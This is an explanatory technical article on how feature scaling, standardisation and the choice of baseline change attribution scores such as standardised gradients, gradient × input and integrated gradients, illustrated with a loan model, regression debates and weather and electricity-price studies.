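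| Model | No scaling | Divided by largest absolute value | Z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.298 | 0.910 | 0.933 |
| Support vector machine | 0.580 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.914 | 0.922 |
| Random forest | 0.924 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| LightGBM | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.926 |

The last two are collections of decision trees. Nearest neighbours and support vector machines both use distances between cases, so they depend on the units of those distances. The network trained for only 0.34 seconds on unscaled inputs, compared with 2.4 seconds on z-scores, so it probably stopped before it had learned much. Pinheiro and colleagues used the default settings for every model, and tuning might have narrowed the gap.

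The differences were smaller on some datasets. In predicting concrete strength, the network explained 80% of the variance without scaling, 75% after division by the largest absolute value and 87% after z-scoring. The random forest explained 89% in all three cases.

Which sensible normalisation is used usually matters less for accuracy than whether the inputs are normalised at all. In *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation* (2026), the average accuracy of a simple network ranged only from 0.815 to 0.828 across nine transformations of the numeric inputs. The type of network matters too. *From Uniform to Learned Knots* (2026) compared z-scoring and min–max scaling with richer encodings, which turn each number into several inputs. The richer encodings helped two simpler kinds of network more than they helped a transformer, the kind of network behind language models.

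Models with similar accuracy can still have different attributions. Suppose two features always have equal values in the data, and a ridge model uses both. The penalty is smallest when they share the slope equally. If the first feature's unit becomes ten times larger, its slope must also become ten times larger to have the same effect, which adds 100 times as much to the penalty. After retraining, the first feature's share of the combined slope, measured in the original unit, falls from half to about 1%, and so does its share of the credit. The predictions hardly change, because with Sₓₓ = 100 and λ = 1 as before, the combined slope only falls from 99.5% to 99.0% of its least-squares value.

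### Did the explanation change, or the model?

When someone rescales the data, retrains and gets different gradients, converting the gradients to a common unit, as described earlier, leaves only the difference between the models. For attribution methods in general, one can re-express the old model in the new units before retraining. Any change in the scores from re-expressing the model comes from the explanation, and any further change after retraining comes from the model, provided the explanation's method and settings stay the same.

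The one-feature ridge example shows why normalising the inputs is useful. Suppose there are 100 cases, so Sₓₓ = 100 means a standard deviation of 1, and the least-squares slope is 2.

| Model | Raw gradient | Standardised gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on x | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Same model, re-expressed for x/10 | 19.8 | 1.98 |
| Retrained on x/10 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

The last raw gradient is about five times the first because the change of unit multiplied the slope by ten and retraining nearly halved the model's response. Someone who compared only those two gradients would wrongly conclude that the feature had become five times as important. The standardised gradient shows only the effect of retraining. If it differs between the first two rows by more than rounding error, someone has made a mistake, such as taking the standard deviations from different samples.

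Comparing predictions is a quicker check. If the old and new models give different predictions for the same people, the model has changed. Matching predictions are weaker evidence that it hasn't. In the example with two equal features, the models make nearly the same predictions on the data but would give different predictions for a person whose two features differed. The comparison should therefore include inputs in which each feature varies separately.

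Preprocessing that discards information does more than re-express the input, even if the model stays frozen. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income classifier fixed and replaced one person's exact age with the median age of one of 12 intervals. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and its Shapley value fell from 0.99 to 0.37. With this replacement, the classifier could no longer use age to distinguish people in the same interval.

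KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows that adding a step that rounds age before a frozen model gives the same KernelSHAP scores as explaining the original model at the rounded age, with the ages in the comparison group rounded too, so the scores change because the input changed. Patel rounded ages in six ways and explained a frozen random forest's predictions for 120 people. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of them, but 45% to 94% kept the same class and had a large change in their KernelSHAP scores. The predicted probability can change even when the class doesn't, so a check on predictions should compare the probabilities.

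Patel also measured how much the scores vary when only the explanation method's random numbers change. KernelSHAP's score for age moved by more than this noise in all six cases. The unnormalised score from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions at random points near the case, did so in only two. A gradient calculated exactly has no sampling noise, but training a network involves chance, in its starting weights and in the order of the data. Before attributing a change in a network's standardised gradients to the new units, one should retrain it several times in the old units to see how much they vary.

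## Which yardstick: sample spread, range or physical unit

The standardised gradient, a feature's slope times its standard deviation, depends on both the model and how much the feature varies in some population. Suppose the lender starts using the same loan model in a town where incomes have a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars instead of 20,000. Income's score falls from 0.80 to 0.40, while age stays at 0.75 and homeownership at 0.49, so income drops from first to last. The model hasn't changed, and people with the same data get the same prediction in either place.

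The standardised gradient can fall even when the model responds more strongly to each dollar of income. If the lender retrains the model for the new town and the income slope rises by half, to 0.00006, income's standardised gradient is 0.60, down from the original 0.80.

### The dispute over standardised coefficients

Statisticians have argued about this for about 70 years, mostly over linear regression, where analysts call the score a standardised coefficient and usually also divide it by the standard deviation of the output. Grace and Bollen (2005), in *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*, trace the practice to Sewall Wright, who in 1921 used standardised variables to develop path analysis, a way of following causes through a chain of regressions. John Tukey criticised the practice in 1954. Wright replied in 1960 that standardised coefficients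 offer an alternative interpretation that can deepen understanding.

King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, invents a regression that predicts yearly visits to the doctor from the fruit people eat. Each extra apple a week goes with 1.5 fewer visits a year, and each extra orange with 0.25 fewer, so apples have the larger effect per piece. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar buys either two apples, which go with 3 fewer visits, or 20 oranges, which go with 5 fewer. Both comparisons make sense because the fruits can be measured in a shared unit, either pieces or dollars. The regression also includes a rating from 1 to 10 of how beneficial people think doctors are, with a slope of 2. King argues that this slope can't be compared with the one for apples, and that standardising doesn't help because it adds no information about how many points of opinion equal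 an apple.

King then shows how one new case can change the standardised coefficient without changing the fitted line. Three cases with x = 2, 4, 4 and y = 5, 5, 6 give a slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. A fourth case, x = 20 and y = 9.5, lies exactly on the fitted line, so the slope remains 0.25. But the standard deviation of x rises from about 1.2 to 8.4, and the standardised coefficient nearly doubles, to 0.98. If the coefficient were not divided by the standard deviation of y, which also grew, it would have risen from 0.29 to 2.10.

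King allows exceptions for attitude scales and some psychological measures, where a standard deviation may be as natural a unit as any other. He says analysts should decide this for each variable separately. In *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (1991), part of a later exchange with the political scientist Robert Luskin, King credits Luskin with clarifying how to get some useful information from standardised coefficients.

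Epidemiologists had the same argument about standardised regression coefficients. *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) rejects them as measures of effect. The University of Virginia Library's tutorial *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* recounts an example from a 1991 follow-up by Greenland and others, with two cholesterol studies, one of people aged 40 to 59 and the other of people aged 60 to 75. If an input varies more in one age group than in the other, the same slope gives two different standardised coefficients, and a reader may mistake a difference in recruitment for a difference in biology. The issue of *Epidemiology* that published the follow-up also carried a reply from the other side, *In Defense of Standardized Regression Coefficients* (1991).

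The tutorial also simulates two populations in which y rises by 2 for each unit of x, but x has a standard deviation of 5 in one and 9 in the other. It draws 250 samples at each of ten sample sizes, from 25 to 250 cases, and converts the fitted slopes to slopes per standard deviation of x. These centre on 10 and 18, although the true slopes per unit are equal. Larger samples only make the difference look more certain, because the estimates cluster more tightly around those two values.

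In another simulation, the slopes are 1 and 2 and the standard deviations are 9 and 4. Multiplying each slope by its standard deviation gives scores of 9 and 8, so the smaller slope gets the larger score. This order is wrong if one unit means the same thing for both slopes, as it does for a single feature in two populations. If the units differ, as with a slope per dollar and a slope per year, the slopes have no correct order.

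The tutorial compares standardising to measuring with an elastic ruler, an image borrowed from John Fox and Sanford Weisberg, who write about regression methods. In the loan example, the ruler for income is 20,000 dollars long in one town and 10,000 in the other.

### Spread when the other inputs stay fixed

Gelman credits Johan Bring (1994) with another objection. A regression slope describes what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, but the usual standard deviation measures how much that feature varies when the others vary too. If homeowners tend to earn more, incomes vary less among people with the same homeownership status than in the whole population, so one overall standard deviation is too large a step for a comparison that holds homeownership constant.

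Bring proposed using a partial standard deviation instead. DescTools' *StdCoef*, a function for the statistical language R, calculates it from the variance inflation factor, a common measure of how well the other features predict this one. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

partial σᵢ = σᵢ · √(1 − Rᵢ²)

where Rᵢ² is the share of feature i's variance that a linear regression on the other features explains.

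This can change a ranking. Suppose income and homeownership have a correlation of 0.5 and age is unrelated to both. Then Rᵢ² is 0.25 for income and homeownership, and each of their scores is multiplied by √0.75, or about 0.87. Income falls from 0.80 to 0.69 and homeownership from 0.49 to 0.42, while age stays at 0.75 and now ranks first.

In a fitted linear regression, this correction ranks features in the same order as their t-statistics. The standard error of a slope is proportional to 1 divided by the feature's partial standard deviation, with the same constant for every feature. The slope times the partial standard deviation is therefore proportional to the slope divided by its standard error, which is the t-statistic. University of Houston's *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, a teaching note based on Bring's article, states this as a theorem: one variable has a larger standardised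 effect than another exactly when it has a larger t-statistic. The ranking therefore reflects how strongly the data show that each slope differs from zero. An engineer may want that ranking, but a slope can clearly differ from zero and still be too small to matter.

### Gelman's defence of a default

Gelman accepts that standardising doesn't establish causation, resolve Bring's objection or make coefficients from different datasets comparable, but argues that the usual alternative, a slope in whatever unit the data file uses, is worse. Some critics say that users should understand their variables well enough to interpret any coefficient. Gelman replies that people run regressions so routinely that they need a routine scale. Gelman divides by two standard deviations, for reasons to do with yes-or-no inputs, and intends the results to appear alongside the original coefficients.

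This is a good argument for standardising when someone has one model, one population and no better information about the features.

### When the spread belongs in the score

Whether a score should reflect a feature's spread depends on the question. If a regulator asks which features account for the differences between applicants' predictions in a given town, the score should change with the population. Income separates applicants less in the second town. If the features are independent, its share of the variance in log-odds falls from 44% to 17%, so it would be a mistake to report 44% for that town. Grace and Bollen cite Lowell Hargens, who similarly argued in 1976 that standardised coefficients are appropriate when a theory is about how much variables vary relative to one another.

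Standardised gradients can show whether a model has changed only if the standard deviations stay fixed. If a lender recalculates the standard deviations every quarter, income's score will fall when applicants' incomes become more alike, even if the model hasn't changed. The lender can avoid this by using one reference population's standard deviations for every comparison. With the step fixed at 20,000 dollars, income's score in the second town's retrained model is 1.20, up from 0.80, which matches the 50% increase in slope.

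The standard deviation is also an estimate that varies by chance from sample to sample. For two independent, normally distributed features measured on 250 people, the ratio of their sample standard deviations has a standard error of about 6%. Income's score in the original population is only 7% higher than age's, so a lender with data on 250 applicants couldn't be confident which feature scores higher, even if it knew both slopes exactly.

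### Ranges, quartiles and median deviations

With min–max scaling, only the lowest and highest cases determine the length of the step, so a single extreme value or typing error can stretch it. Even without errors, the range tends to widen as the sample grows.

The University of Virginia Library mentions two measures of spread that resist extreme values. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their median. To see the difference, suppose 1,000 applicants have roughly bell-shaped incomes between 5,000 and 125,000 dollars, with a standard deviation of 20,000. Then one person with an income of 2 million dollars applies.

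| Step for income | Length before | Score before | Length after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 120,000 | 4.8 | 1,995,000 | 79.8 |
| Standard deviation | 20,000 | 0.80 | about 65,000 | 2.6 |
| Interquartile range | about 27,000 | 1.08 | about 27,000 | 1.08 |
| Median absolute deviation | about 13,500 | 0.54 | about 13,500 | 0.54 |

One applicant in a thousand triples the score per standard deviation, but the last two scores hardly change. Scores differ in size between rows because the steps differ in length, so an analyst must use the same measure for every feature.

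Resistant measures of spread fail in another way. They ignore rare extreme values, which are sometimes errors but sometimes the most important cases. If more than three-quarters of applicants have never defaulted on a loan, the interquartile range and median absolute deviation of the number of past defaults are both zero. The feature then scores zero however steep its slope, although a past default may be the most important fact about the few applicants who have one.

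### Steps that come from knowledge of the subject

An analyst who knows the subject can choose the steps directly. One of Gelman's options is to compare a 30-year-old with a 60-year-old. Grace and Bollen suggest a "relevant range" for each variable, which covers the values that researchers are likely to meet or care about. They illustrate it with 90 sites in southern California that burned in 1993. The outcome is the percentage of the ground that plants covered in the first spring after the fire. The inputs are the site's elevation, the age of the shrubs before the fire, and the severity of the fire, measured by the thickness of the thinnest remaining twigs. They altered some of the correlations for the example but kept the real scales.

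Multiplying their regression slopes by the two kinds of step gives these changes in plant cover:

| Input | Slope | Standard deviation | Change per standard deviation | Relevant range | Change over relevant range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire severity | −7.96 per mm | 1.65 mm | −13.1 | 7.0 mm | −55.7 |
| Elevation | 0.038 per m | 258 m | 9.8 | 1,165 m | 44.3 |
| Age of shrubs | 0.149 per year | 12.6 years | 1.9 | 60 years | 8.9 |

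Elevation would rank last by raw slope, because a metre is a very small change in height on a mountain. Multiplying each slope by either the input's standard deviation or its relevant range moves elevation to second. The two methods agree here because each relevant range is between 4.2 and 4.8 standard deviations long. They would disagree if one input had a few extreme values or if the sample covered only part of the range of interest.

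The relevant range stays the same when a new sample arrives, but using it means assuming that the slope holds over a long distance. Grace and Bollen therefore limited the elevation range to the heights in their data. The assumption is especially doubtful for a neural network.

Shorter steps are often more useful as well as more accurate. Over the next year, an applicant in the loan example might earn 3,000 dollars more, will be one year older, and might buy or sell a home. These changes would shift the log-odds by 0.12, 0.05 and 1.0 respectively. A lender worried about mistakes on the application form would use different steps. If stated incomes are typically wrong by 5,000 dollars, and the lender checks age and homeownership against documents, the scores are 0.20 for income and zero for the other two. Neither set of steps can be calculated from past applicants' features alone, so someone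 has to choose and justify them.

### Electricity prices

Published studies of networks with inputs in different units usually use the scale the network was trained on. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (Pesenti and O'Sullivan, 2025) studies five networks that each predict the next day's 24 hourly prices in one market: Germany, France, Belgium, the Nordic countries or northern Illinois. The inputs include earlier prices, in euros or dollars per megawatt-hour, and forecasts of demand and generation, in units of power. The networks were trained on normalised inputs and outputs. To compute the gradients, Pesenti and O'Sullivan kept the inputs normalised but converted the outputs back to their original units, so each gradient is a change in price per normalised unit of an input.

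Putting the outputs back in currency makes the sizes meaningful to a trader. But a normalised unit differs from market to market, because tuning chose a different input scaling for different networks. The German network used the standard deviation, the Nordic one used scaling by the median, and the other three used the inverse hyperbolic sine, or arcsinh. This function is close to a straight line near zero and to a logarithm for large values. If u is the input before this transformation and v = arcsinh(u), the chain rule gives

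∂f/∂v = √(1 + u²) · ∂f/∂u

The slopes with respect to u and v are equal at u = 0, but at u = 3 the slope with respect to v is 3.2 times as large. Even within one market, the same small step in v therefore corresponds to a larger change in u as the input moves away from zero. A large gradient in the French results doesn't mean the same thing as a large gradient in the German results.

The study mostly avoids this problem because it uses gradients for direction and Shapley values for importance. All these scalings are increasing functions, so they do not change the sign of a slope. In France, almost all the gradients of prices after 5 am with respect to forecast demand before 5 am were negative, while those for demand later in the day were mostly positive. Pesenti and O'Sullivan suggest that high demand at night forces inflexible power stations to start up, which then produce too much electricity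 later in the day. However, even if the gradients describe the model's behaviour correctly, they may not describe the market correctly.

### Temperature, wind and moisture in weather models

AI weather models take grids of current temperatures, wind speeds, humidities and other atmospheric quantities, and predict the state of the atmosphere some hours later. Researchers use gradients to find which parts of the initial state a forecast depends on, so they have to compare the effect of a change in kelvins with the effect of a change in metres per second.

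Z-scoring is the usual solution. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) calculates gradients for a model that forecasts the weather from observations. Both inputs and outputs are standardised, so each gradient is in standard deviations of output per standard deviation of input. One example relates satellite measurements to the air temperature 12 hours later at Kerguelen, islands in the southern Indian Ocean.

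The size of a standard deviation depends on which cases it is calculated over. In *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) use 65 years of climate data to standardise most variables separately at every latitude, longitude and pressure level. A step is then one standard deviation of the local climate, which is fewer degrees where temperature varies less. They find that forecast errors are more sensitive to surface temperature over the sea than over land or ice. Sea temperatures generally vary less than land temperatures, so measuring sensitivity per degree would make the contrast even greater.

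Perkan and colleagues also state that their standardised gradients are equivalent to gradients in the original units. The chain rule doesn't support this in general. For a single output variable,

raw gradient = (σ of the output / σ of the input) × gradient between standardised variables

and their proof cancels the two standard deviations as if they were the same. That is legitimate for the effect of a variable on itself at the same place. If wind has a standard deviation of 10 metres per second and temperature one of 5 kelvins, the raw gradient of wind with respect to temperature is twice the standardised one. The maps of sensitivity are valid as standardised results, but a reader can't take them as slopes per degree.

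Some comparisons don't need a common step. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) measures how closely a network's gradients match those of a physical model. It calculates the relative error separately for temperature and for velocity, so the units cancel before it combines the two results, though giving them equal weight is still a choice.

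In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) studied cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in 2010. They used a network with 73 input variables to calculate how the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. They then compared the results with those of a physics-based model.

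They report the gradients on two scales. Gradients in physical units suit the comparison with the physics-based model, while standardised gradients suit comparisons between variables within the network. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two scales, but the figure caption assigns them as here, which agrees with the chain rule.) The network and the physics-based model gave very similar spatial patterns, both with a narrow band of moist air where extra moisture would strengthen the storm.

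A review, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), describes this band as the primary driver of the storm in both models. The standardised gradients are less clear-cut, because the network's largest ones were for geopotential, which is closely related to the height at which the air reaches a given pressure. The physics-based model does not have geopotential as an input. Baño-Medina and colleagues say that the network's strong dependence on geopotential partly masks the influence of the other variables.

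The choice of standard deviation may contribute to that ranking. Unlike Perkan and colleagues, Baño-Medina and colleagues used one standard deviation per variable for the whole globe. One step in temperature therefore reflects the contrast between the tropics and the poles, which is much larger than any likely error in the measured temperature near a storm. Variables differ in how much of their global variation comes from this contrast, so local standard deviations could produce a different ranking.

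For their next experiment, they used steps closer to real errors. They changed the initial state in the direction that should strengthen the storm, with a change in each variable X of

ΔX = 0.4 · (X at the end of the forecast − X at the start)² · ∂KE/∂X

where KE is the kinetic energy. The squared factor does the work of a yardstick. If the unit of X becomes c times larger, the gradient becomes c times as large and the squared difference 1/c² times as large, so ΔX becomes 1/c times as large, exactly as the number for the same physical change should. A step along the raw gradient alone lacks this property, which is why the direction of steepest ascent in the loan model depended on the unit of income.

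They chose the factor of 0.4 to make the changes comparable to the errors in weather analyses, which reach about 1 metre per second for wind and 1 kelvin for temperature. Adding the changes raised the kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting them lowered it by about as much. This near symmetry suggests that the network responds almost linearly to changes of this size, and that the gradients therefore predict their effects reasonably well. It does not show whether the response stays linear over a full global standard deviation.

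## Multiplying by the input, and the zero point this assumes

Standard deviations, ranges and typical errors give every applicant the same step. The other common correction takes the step from the applicant's own data. Gradient × input multiplies the slope for each feature by that feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the slope by the input value cancels the unit, because a unit c times as large makes the slope c times as large and the value 1/c times as large. The applicant's income therefore scores 2.08 whether the lender records it in dollars or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

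Each score is in the unit of the output, here log-odds, so we can add the scores as well as rank them. The applicant's scores of 2.08 for income, 1.50 for age and 1.00 for homeownership add up to 4.58. This equals the whole prediction because the loan model is linear and has no intercept, the constant that many linear models add to every prediction. With an intercept, the scores add up to the prediction minus the intercept. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* describes multiplying coefficients by values as the usual way to inspect a linear model.

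*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) applied the same product to neural networks. They found that it gave much clearer pictures than the gradient alone, and interpreted it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input became zero. Zero is therefore the reference point, although it doesn't appear in the formula. They also showed that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through a network, gives the same scores if the network is built from piecewise linear functions and the calculation includes its bias terms.

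### Slopes and contributions in the same unit

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between a slope and a contribution with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

The person puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. An extra dollar in the second adds 10 dollars to the final capital, against 1.05 for the first, so the slopes favour the second. But the first investment contributes 105,000 dollars of the final 115,000, and the second only 10,000. (Their text has 1,000 for the last figure, but this is a misprint, because the total is 115,000.)

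The contributions rank the two investments in the opposite order from the slopes because the first investment is 100 times as large, while its slope is only about a tenth as steep. The reversal isn't due to units, since both inputs are in dollars, and recording both in cents would divide both slopes by 100 without changing their order. The slopes are useful for deciding where to invest another dollar, while the contributions show how much of the 115,000 dollars came from each investment.

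Ancona and colleagues call the slopes local attributions, because they describe the effect of very small changes to the input, and call the contributions global attributions. The second name is confusing because a global attribution explains one prediction, unlike the global importance described earlier.

They also write that the two kinds converge when the model is linear. This can't mean that the two kinds give the same scores, since the investment model is linear and the two rankings are opposite. They prove only that several global methods agree with each other on a linear model. Gradient × input, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, and setting one feature at a time to zero all give the slope times the value.

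### The choice of zero

Multiplying by the value removes the dependence on the size of the unit, but the value also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 for each degree Celsius, so that f = 0.1 · T, and the temperature is 20 °C. The prediction is 2.0. Re-expressing the model for other temperature scales changes the slope and adds a constant, but the prediction stays at 2.0:

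| Scale | Temperature | Slope | Constant | Gradient × input | Contribution measured from 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 20 | 0.100 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Fahrenheit | 68 | 0.056 | −1.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Kelvin | 293.15 | 0.100 | −27.3 | 29.3 | 1.0 |

If another feature of the same model scored 3.0, temperature would rank below it in Celsius and above it in Fahrenheit.

A short calculation shows why. Let u = (x − a)/c be the new way of recording x, where a is the old value that the new scale labels zero. The slope with respect to u is c · ∂f/∂x, so gradient × input becomes

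u · ∂g/∂u = (x − a)/c · c · ∂f/∂x = (x − a) · ∂f/∂x

The unit c cancels, but a remains. Zero is −17.8 °C on the Fahrenheit scale and −273.15 °C, or absolute zero, on the kelvin scale. The Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin scores are therefore the effects of warming to 20 °C from 0 °C, −17.8 °C and −273.15 °C respectively.

The remedy is to choose an explicit baseline x′ and convert it along with the data. The score (x − x′) · ∂f/∂x is then the same on every scale, as the last column of the table shows. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) lists this property among its axioms as affine scale invariance.

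For some features, zero is a natural baseline. An investment of zero dollars contributes nothing to the final capital, and zero is the same amount in dollars, euros or cents. For a calendar year or a temperature in Celsius, zero is set by convention. For age, zero is a real value but an odd comparison, because the applicant's score of 1.50 is then the difference between a borrower aged 30 and one aged 0.

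### Two networks with the same outputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, moved the zero point of a neural network's inputs to see whether the explanations changed. Their first network recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small pictures, with an accuracy of 98.3%. Its inputs were pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. For the second network they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. If a unit in that layer has weights w and constant b, and m is the shift they added to the input, the new constant is b − w·m, because

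w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Everything after this step was the same in both networks, so they gave the same output for each picture.

The gradients were identical too, but the gradient × input maps were not. MNIST digits are white on black. In the first network's input, the black background is 0, so it scores 0. In the second network's input, the background is −1 and the white strokes are 0, so the strokes score 0 instead.

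With integrated gradients, the result depended on the reference point. An all-zero reference is a black picture for the first network and a white one for the second, and the two maps differed. When Kindermans and colleagues set every pixel of the reference to the smallest value in the data, the reference was black for both networks and the maps were the same.

They then added a checkerboard pattern to the pictures, so that the shift varied from pixel to pixel. Every reference point they tried for integrated gradients now gave different maps for the two networks, and the checkerboard appeared in the explanation, because they kept the reference uniform. If they had also added the checkerboard to the original black reference, x − x′ would have been the same for both networks, and so would the maps.

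In their last experiment, they chose a shift that would make the explanation look like a drawing of a cat. If s is the map they want and g is the gradient for one picture x, the shift m = s/g − x gives gradient × input scores of g · (x + m) = s. They limited the shift to ±0.3 to keep the digit visible, and the explanation for the digit still showed a cat. Only PatternAttribution resisted all these shifts, because it calculates its reference point from the covariance of the data, and adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its covariances.

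A person who sees a cat in the explanation of a digit knows something is wrong. Kindermans and colleagues point out that such errors are much harder to notice in audio or language models. They are also much harder to notice in a table of lending data, where a shifted score still looks plausible.

### How preprocessing sets the baseline

Adding a checkerboard to a picture is an artificial test, but subtracting a different constant from each input is routine. Z-scoring does it to every column of a table. With a = μ and c = σ, the formula above gives

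gradient × input after z-scoring = (x − μ) · ∂f/∂x

so the baseline is now the mean. The standard deviation cancels, which means that only the subtraction matters for this score. Min–max scaling sets the baseline to the smallest observed value, or to the middle of the range if the scale runs from −1 to 1. Dividing by the largest absolute value leaves the baseline at the original zero.

The differences are large in the loan model. Suppose the smallest observed values are an income of 0, an age of 18 and no home. Re-expressing the same model for each kind of input gives these scores for the applicant:

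| Inputs | Implied baseline | Income | Age | Homeowner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | Zero | 2.08 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 4.58 |
| Min–max scaled | Minima | 2.08 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 3.68 |
| Z-scored | Means | 0.08 | −0.75 | 0.40 | −0.27 |

Income ranks first in the top two rows and last in the third. Age has the same slope throughout, 0.05 per year, but its attribution changes sign because 30 is above a baseline of zero and below a baseline of the average applicant's age. The lender could tell the applicant that their age helped or that it hurt, and either statement would be correct for its baseline. The preprocessing sets that baseline, and the programmer who chose it may never have thought about explanations.

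Studies often describe the baseline in terms of the processed inputs. For one image network, Shrikumar and colleagues used a reference of all zeros after preprocessing. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on sequences of numbers from topology and calculated integrated gradients from zero in standardised coordinates, which is the average input.

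Ancona and colleagues give the black image and the zero input as examples of possible baselines. In their digit experiments these are different images, because they scaled the pixels from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, which makes zero mid-grey. In one map of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the black area in the middle of the digit. If they had coded black as 0, those pixels would have had the baseline value and a score of exactly zero.

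Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data as a partial fix. Subtracting each pixel's mean removes any constant shift, so their two networks would have the same implied baseline and the same maps. This makes the scores reproducible, but whether the mean is a useful baseline depends on what the user wants to know.

### Features at their baseline value

A feature at its baseline value scores zero under any method of this kind, however steep its slope. Suppose the baseline is the mean income of 50,000 dollars and an applicant earns exactly that. Income then scores zero, although another 20,000 dollars would add 0.80 to the log-odds.

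A score of zero for income is right if the question is why this applicant's prediction differs from the baseline prediction. The applicant's income is the same as the baseline's, so it can't account for any of the difference. Giving income a nonzero score because its slope is steep would treat a possible effect as an actual one.

A value can matter to a prediction even when it equals the baseline. Suppose the lender adds savings to the model and refuses an applicant who has none. If the baseline is zero, savings get no credit, although the lack of savings may be the reason for the refusal. Similarly, if the baseline is a black image, the black parts of a picture score zero even if the network recognises a black cat by them. Kindermans and colleagues criticise gradient × input for this, since it can give credit only to inputs that aren't zero. Ancona and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the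 fact that most networks have no way to remove a feature. The baseline value has to stand for "missing", but real inputs can also have that value.

Changing the baseline helps in any particular case. If savings are measured from the average, an applicant with none gets a negative score, but an applicant with average savings now gets zero. Sarpong and Commey describe a proposal to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. In a linear model, this gives the same scores as using the mean as the baseline, because the average of (x − x′) · slope over all baselines is (x − mean) · slope. An applicant with average savings therefore still gets zero for them. A lender who also wants to show what could change the prediction can report the slopes next to the contributions.

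### One slope over a long distance

In a nonlinear model, gradient × input applies the slope at the input to the whole distance from zero, so it can greatly overestimate or underestimate how much the output changes over that distance.

In the earlier variant of the loan model, where income above 60,000 dollars has no further effect, an applicant who earns 90,000 gets a gradient × input score of zero for income, even though raising income from 0 to 90,000 adds 0.00004 × 60,000 = 2.40 to the log-odds. The score can also be too large. For f = x² at x = 3, the slope is 6 and gradient × input is 18, twice the output of 9.

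Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose an axiom called sensitivity that rules out the first failure. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score.

The failure is common in real networks. In an example from the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, an image network gave a picture of a fireboat a 0.999961 probability of being a fireboat, but the gradient × input scores for all the pixels added up to only 0.000046. When the researchers gradually dimmed the picture to black, the probability hardly changed until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original. The gradient at full brightness is therefore almost no help in explaining why the network recognised the boat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, had already found such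 flat regions in several kinds of network and for many inputs.

Part of the flatness comes from the probability curve. Shrikumar and colleagues advise explaining the score that is converted to a probability, rather than the probability itself. That doesn't help if units inside the network are also flat. In a small network they give as an example, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when both inputs move from 0 to −1, although both slopes at −1 are zero. They also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Gradient × input missed GATA. Their method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity at a reference input, found both.

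Gradient × input satisfies completeness for some nonlinear models. Sarpong and Commey write that it does so only for linear models, but f = max(x₁, x₂) is a counterexample. At (3, 1) the slopes are 1 and 0, so the scores are 3 and 0, which add up to the output of 3. This works because the slopes stay the same from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Completeness also holds for networks built from rectified linear units, which output the larger of their input and zero, if the network has no added constants. Moving the zero point of the inputs adds such constants, so preprocessing can break completeness.

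### Averaging the slope along the way

Integrated gradients fixes the problem by averaging each slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline income of zero, the income slope for the applicant who earns 90,000 dollars is 0.00004 for the first two-thirds of the line and zero for the rest. The average slope is 0.0000267, and multiplying it by 90,000 gives the correct 2.40.

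The scores satisfy completeness because together they include every small change in the output along the line. When α increases by a tiny amount dα, feature i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα, which changes the output by that distance times the current slope for that feature. Adding these changes over all features and all steps gives f(x) − f(x′). Integrated gradients adds the same changes separately for each feature, so the scores also sum to f(x) − f(x′).

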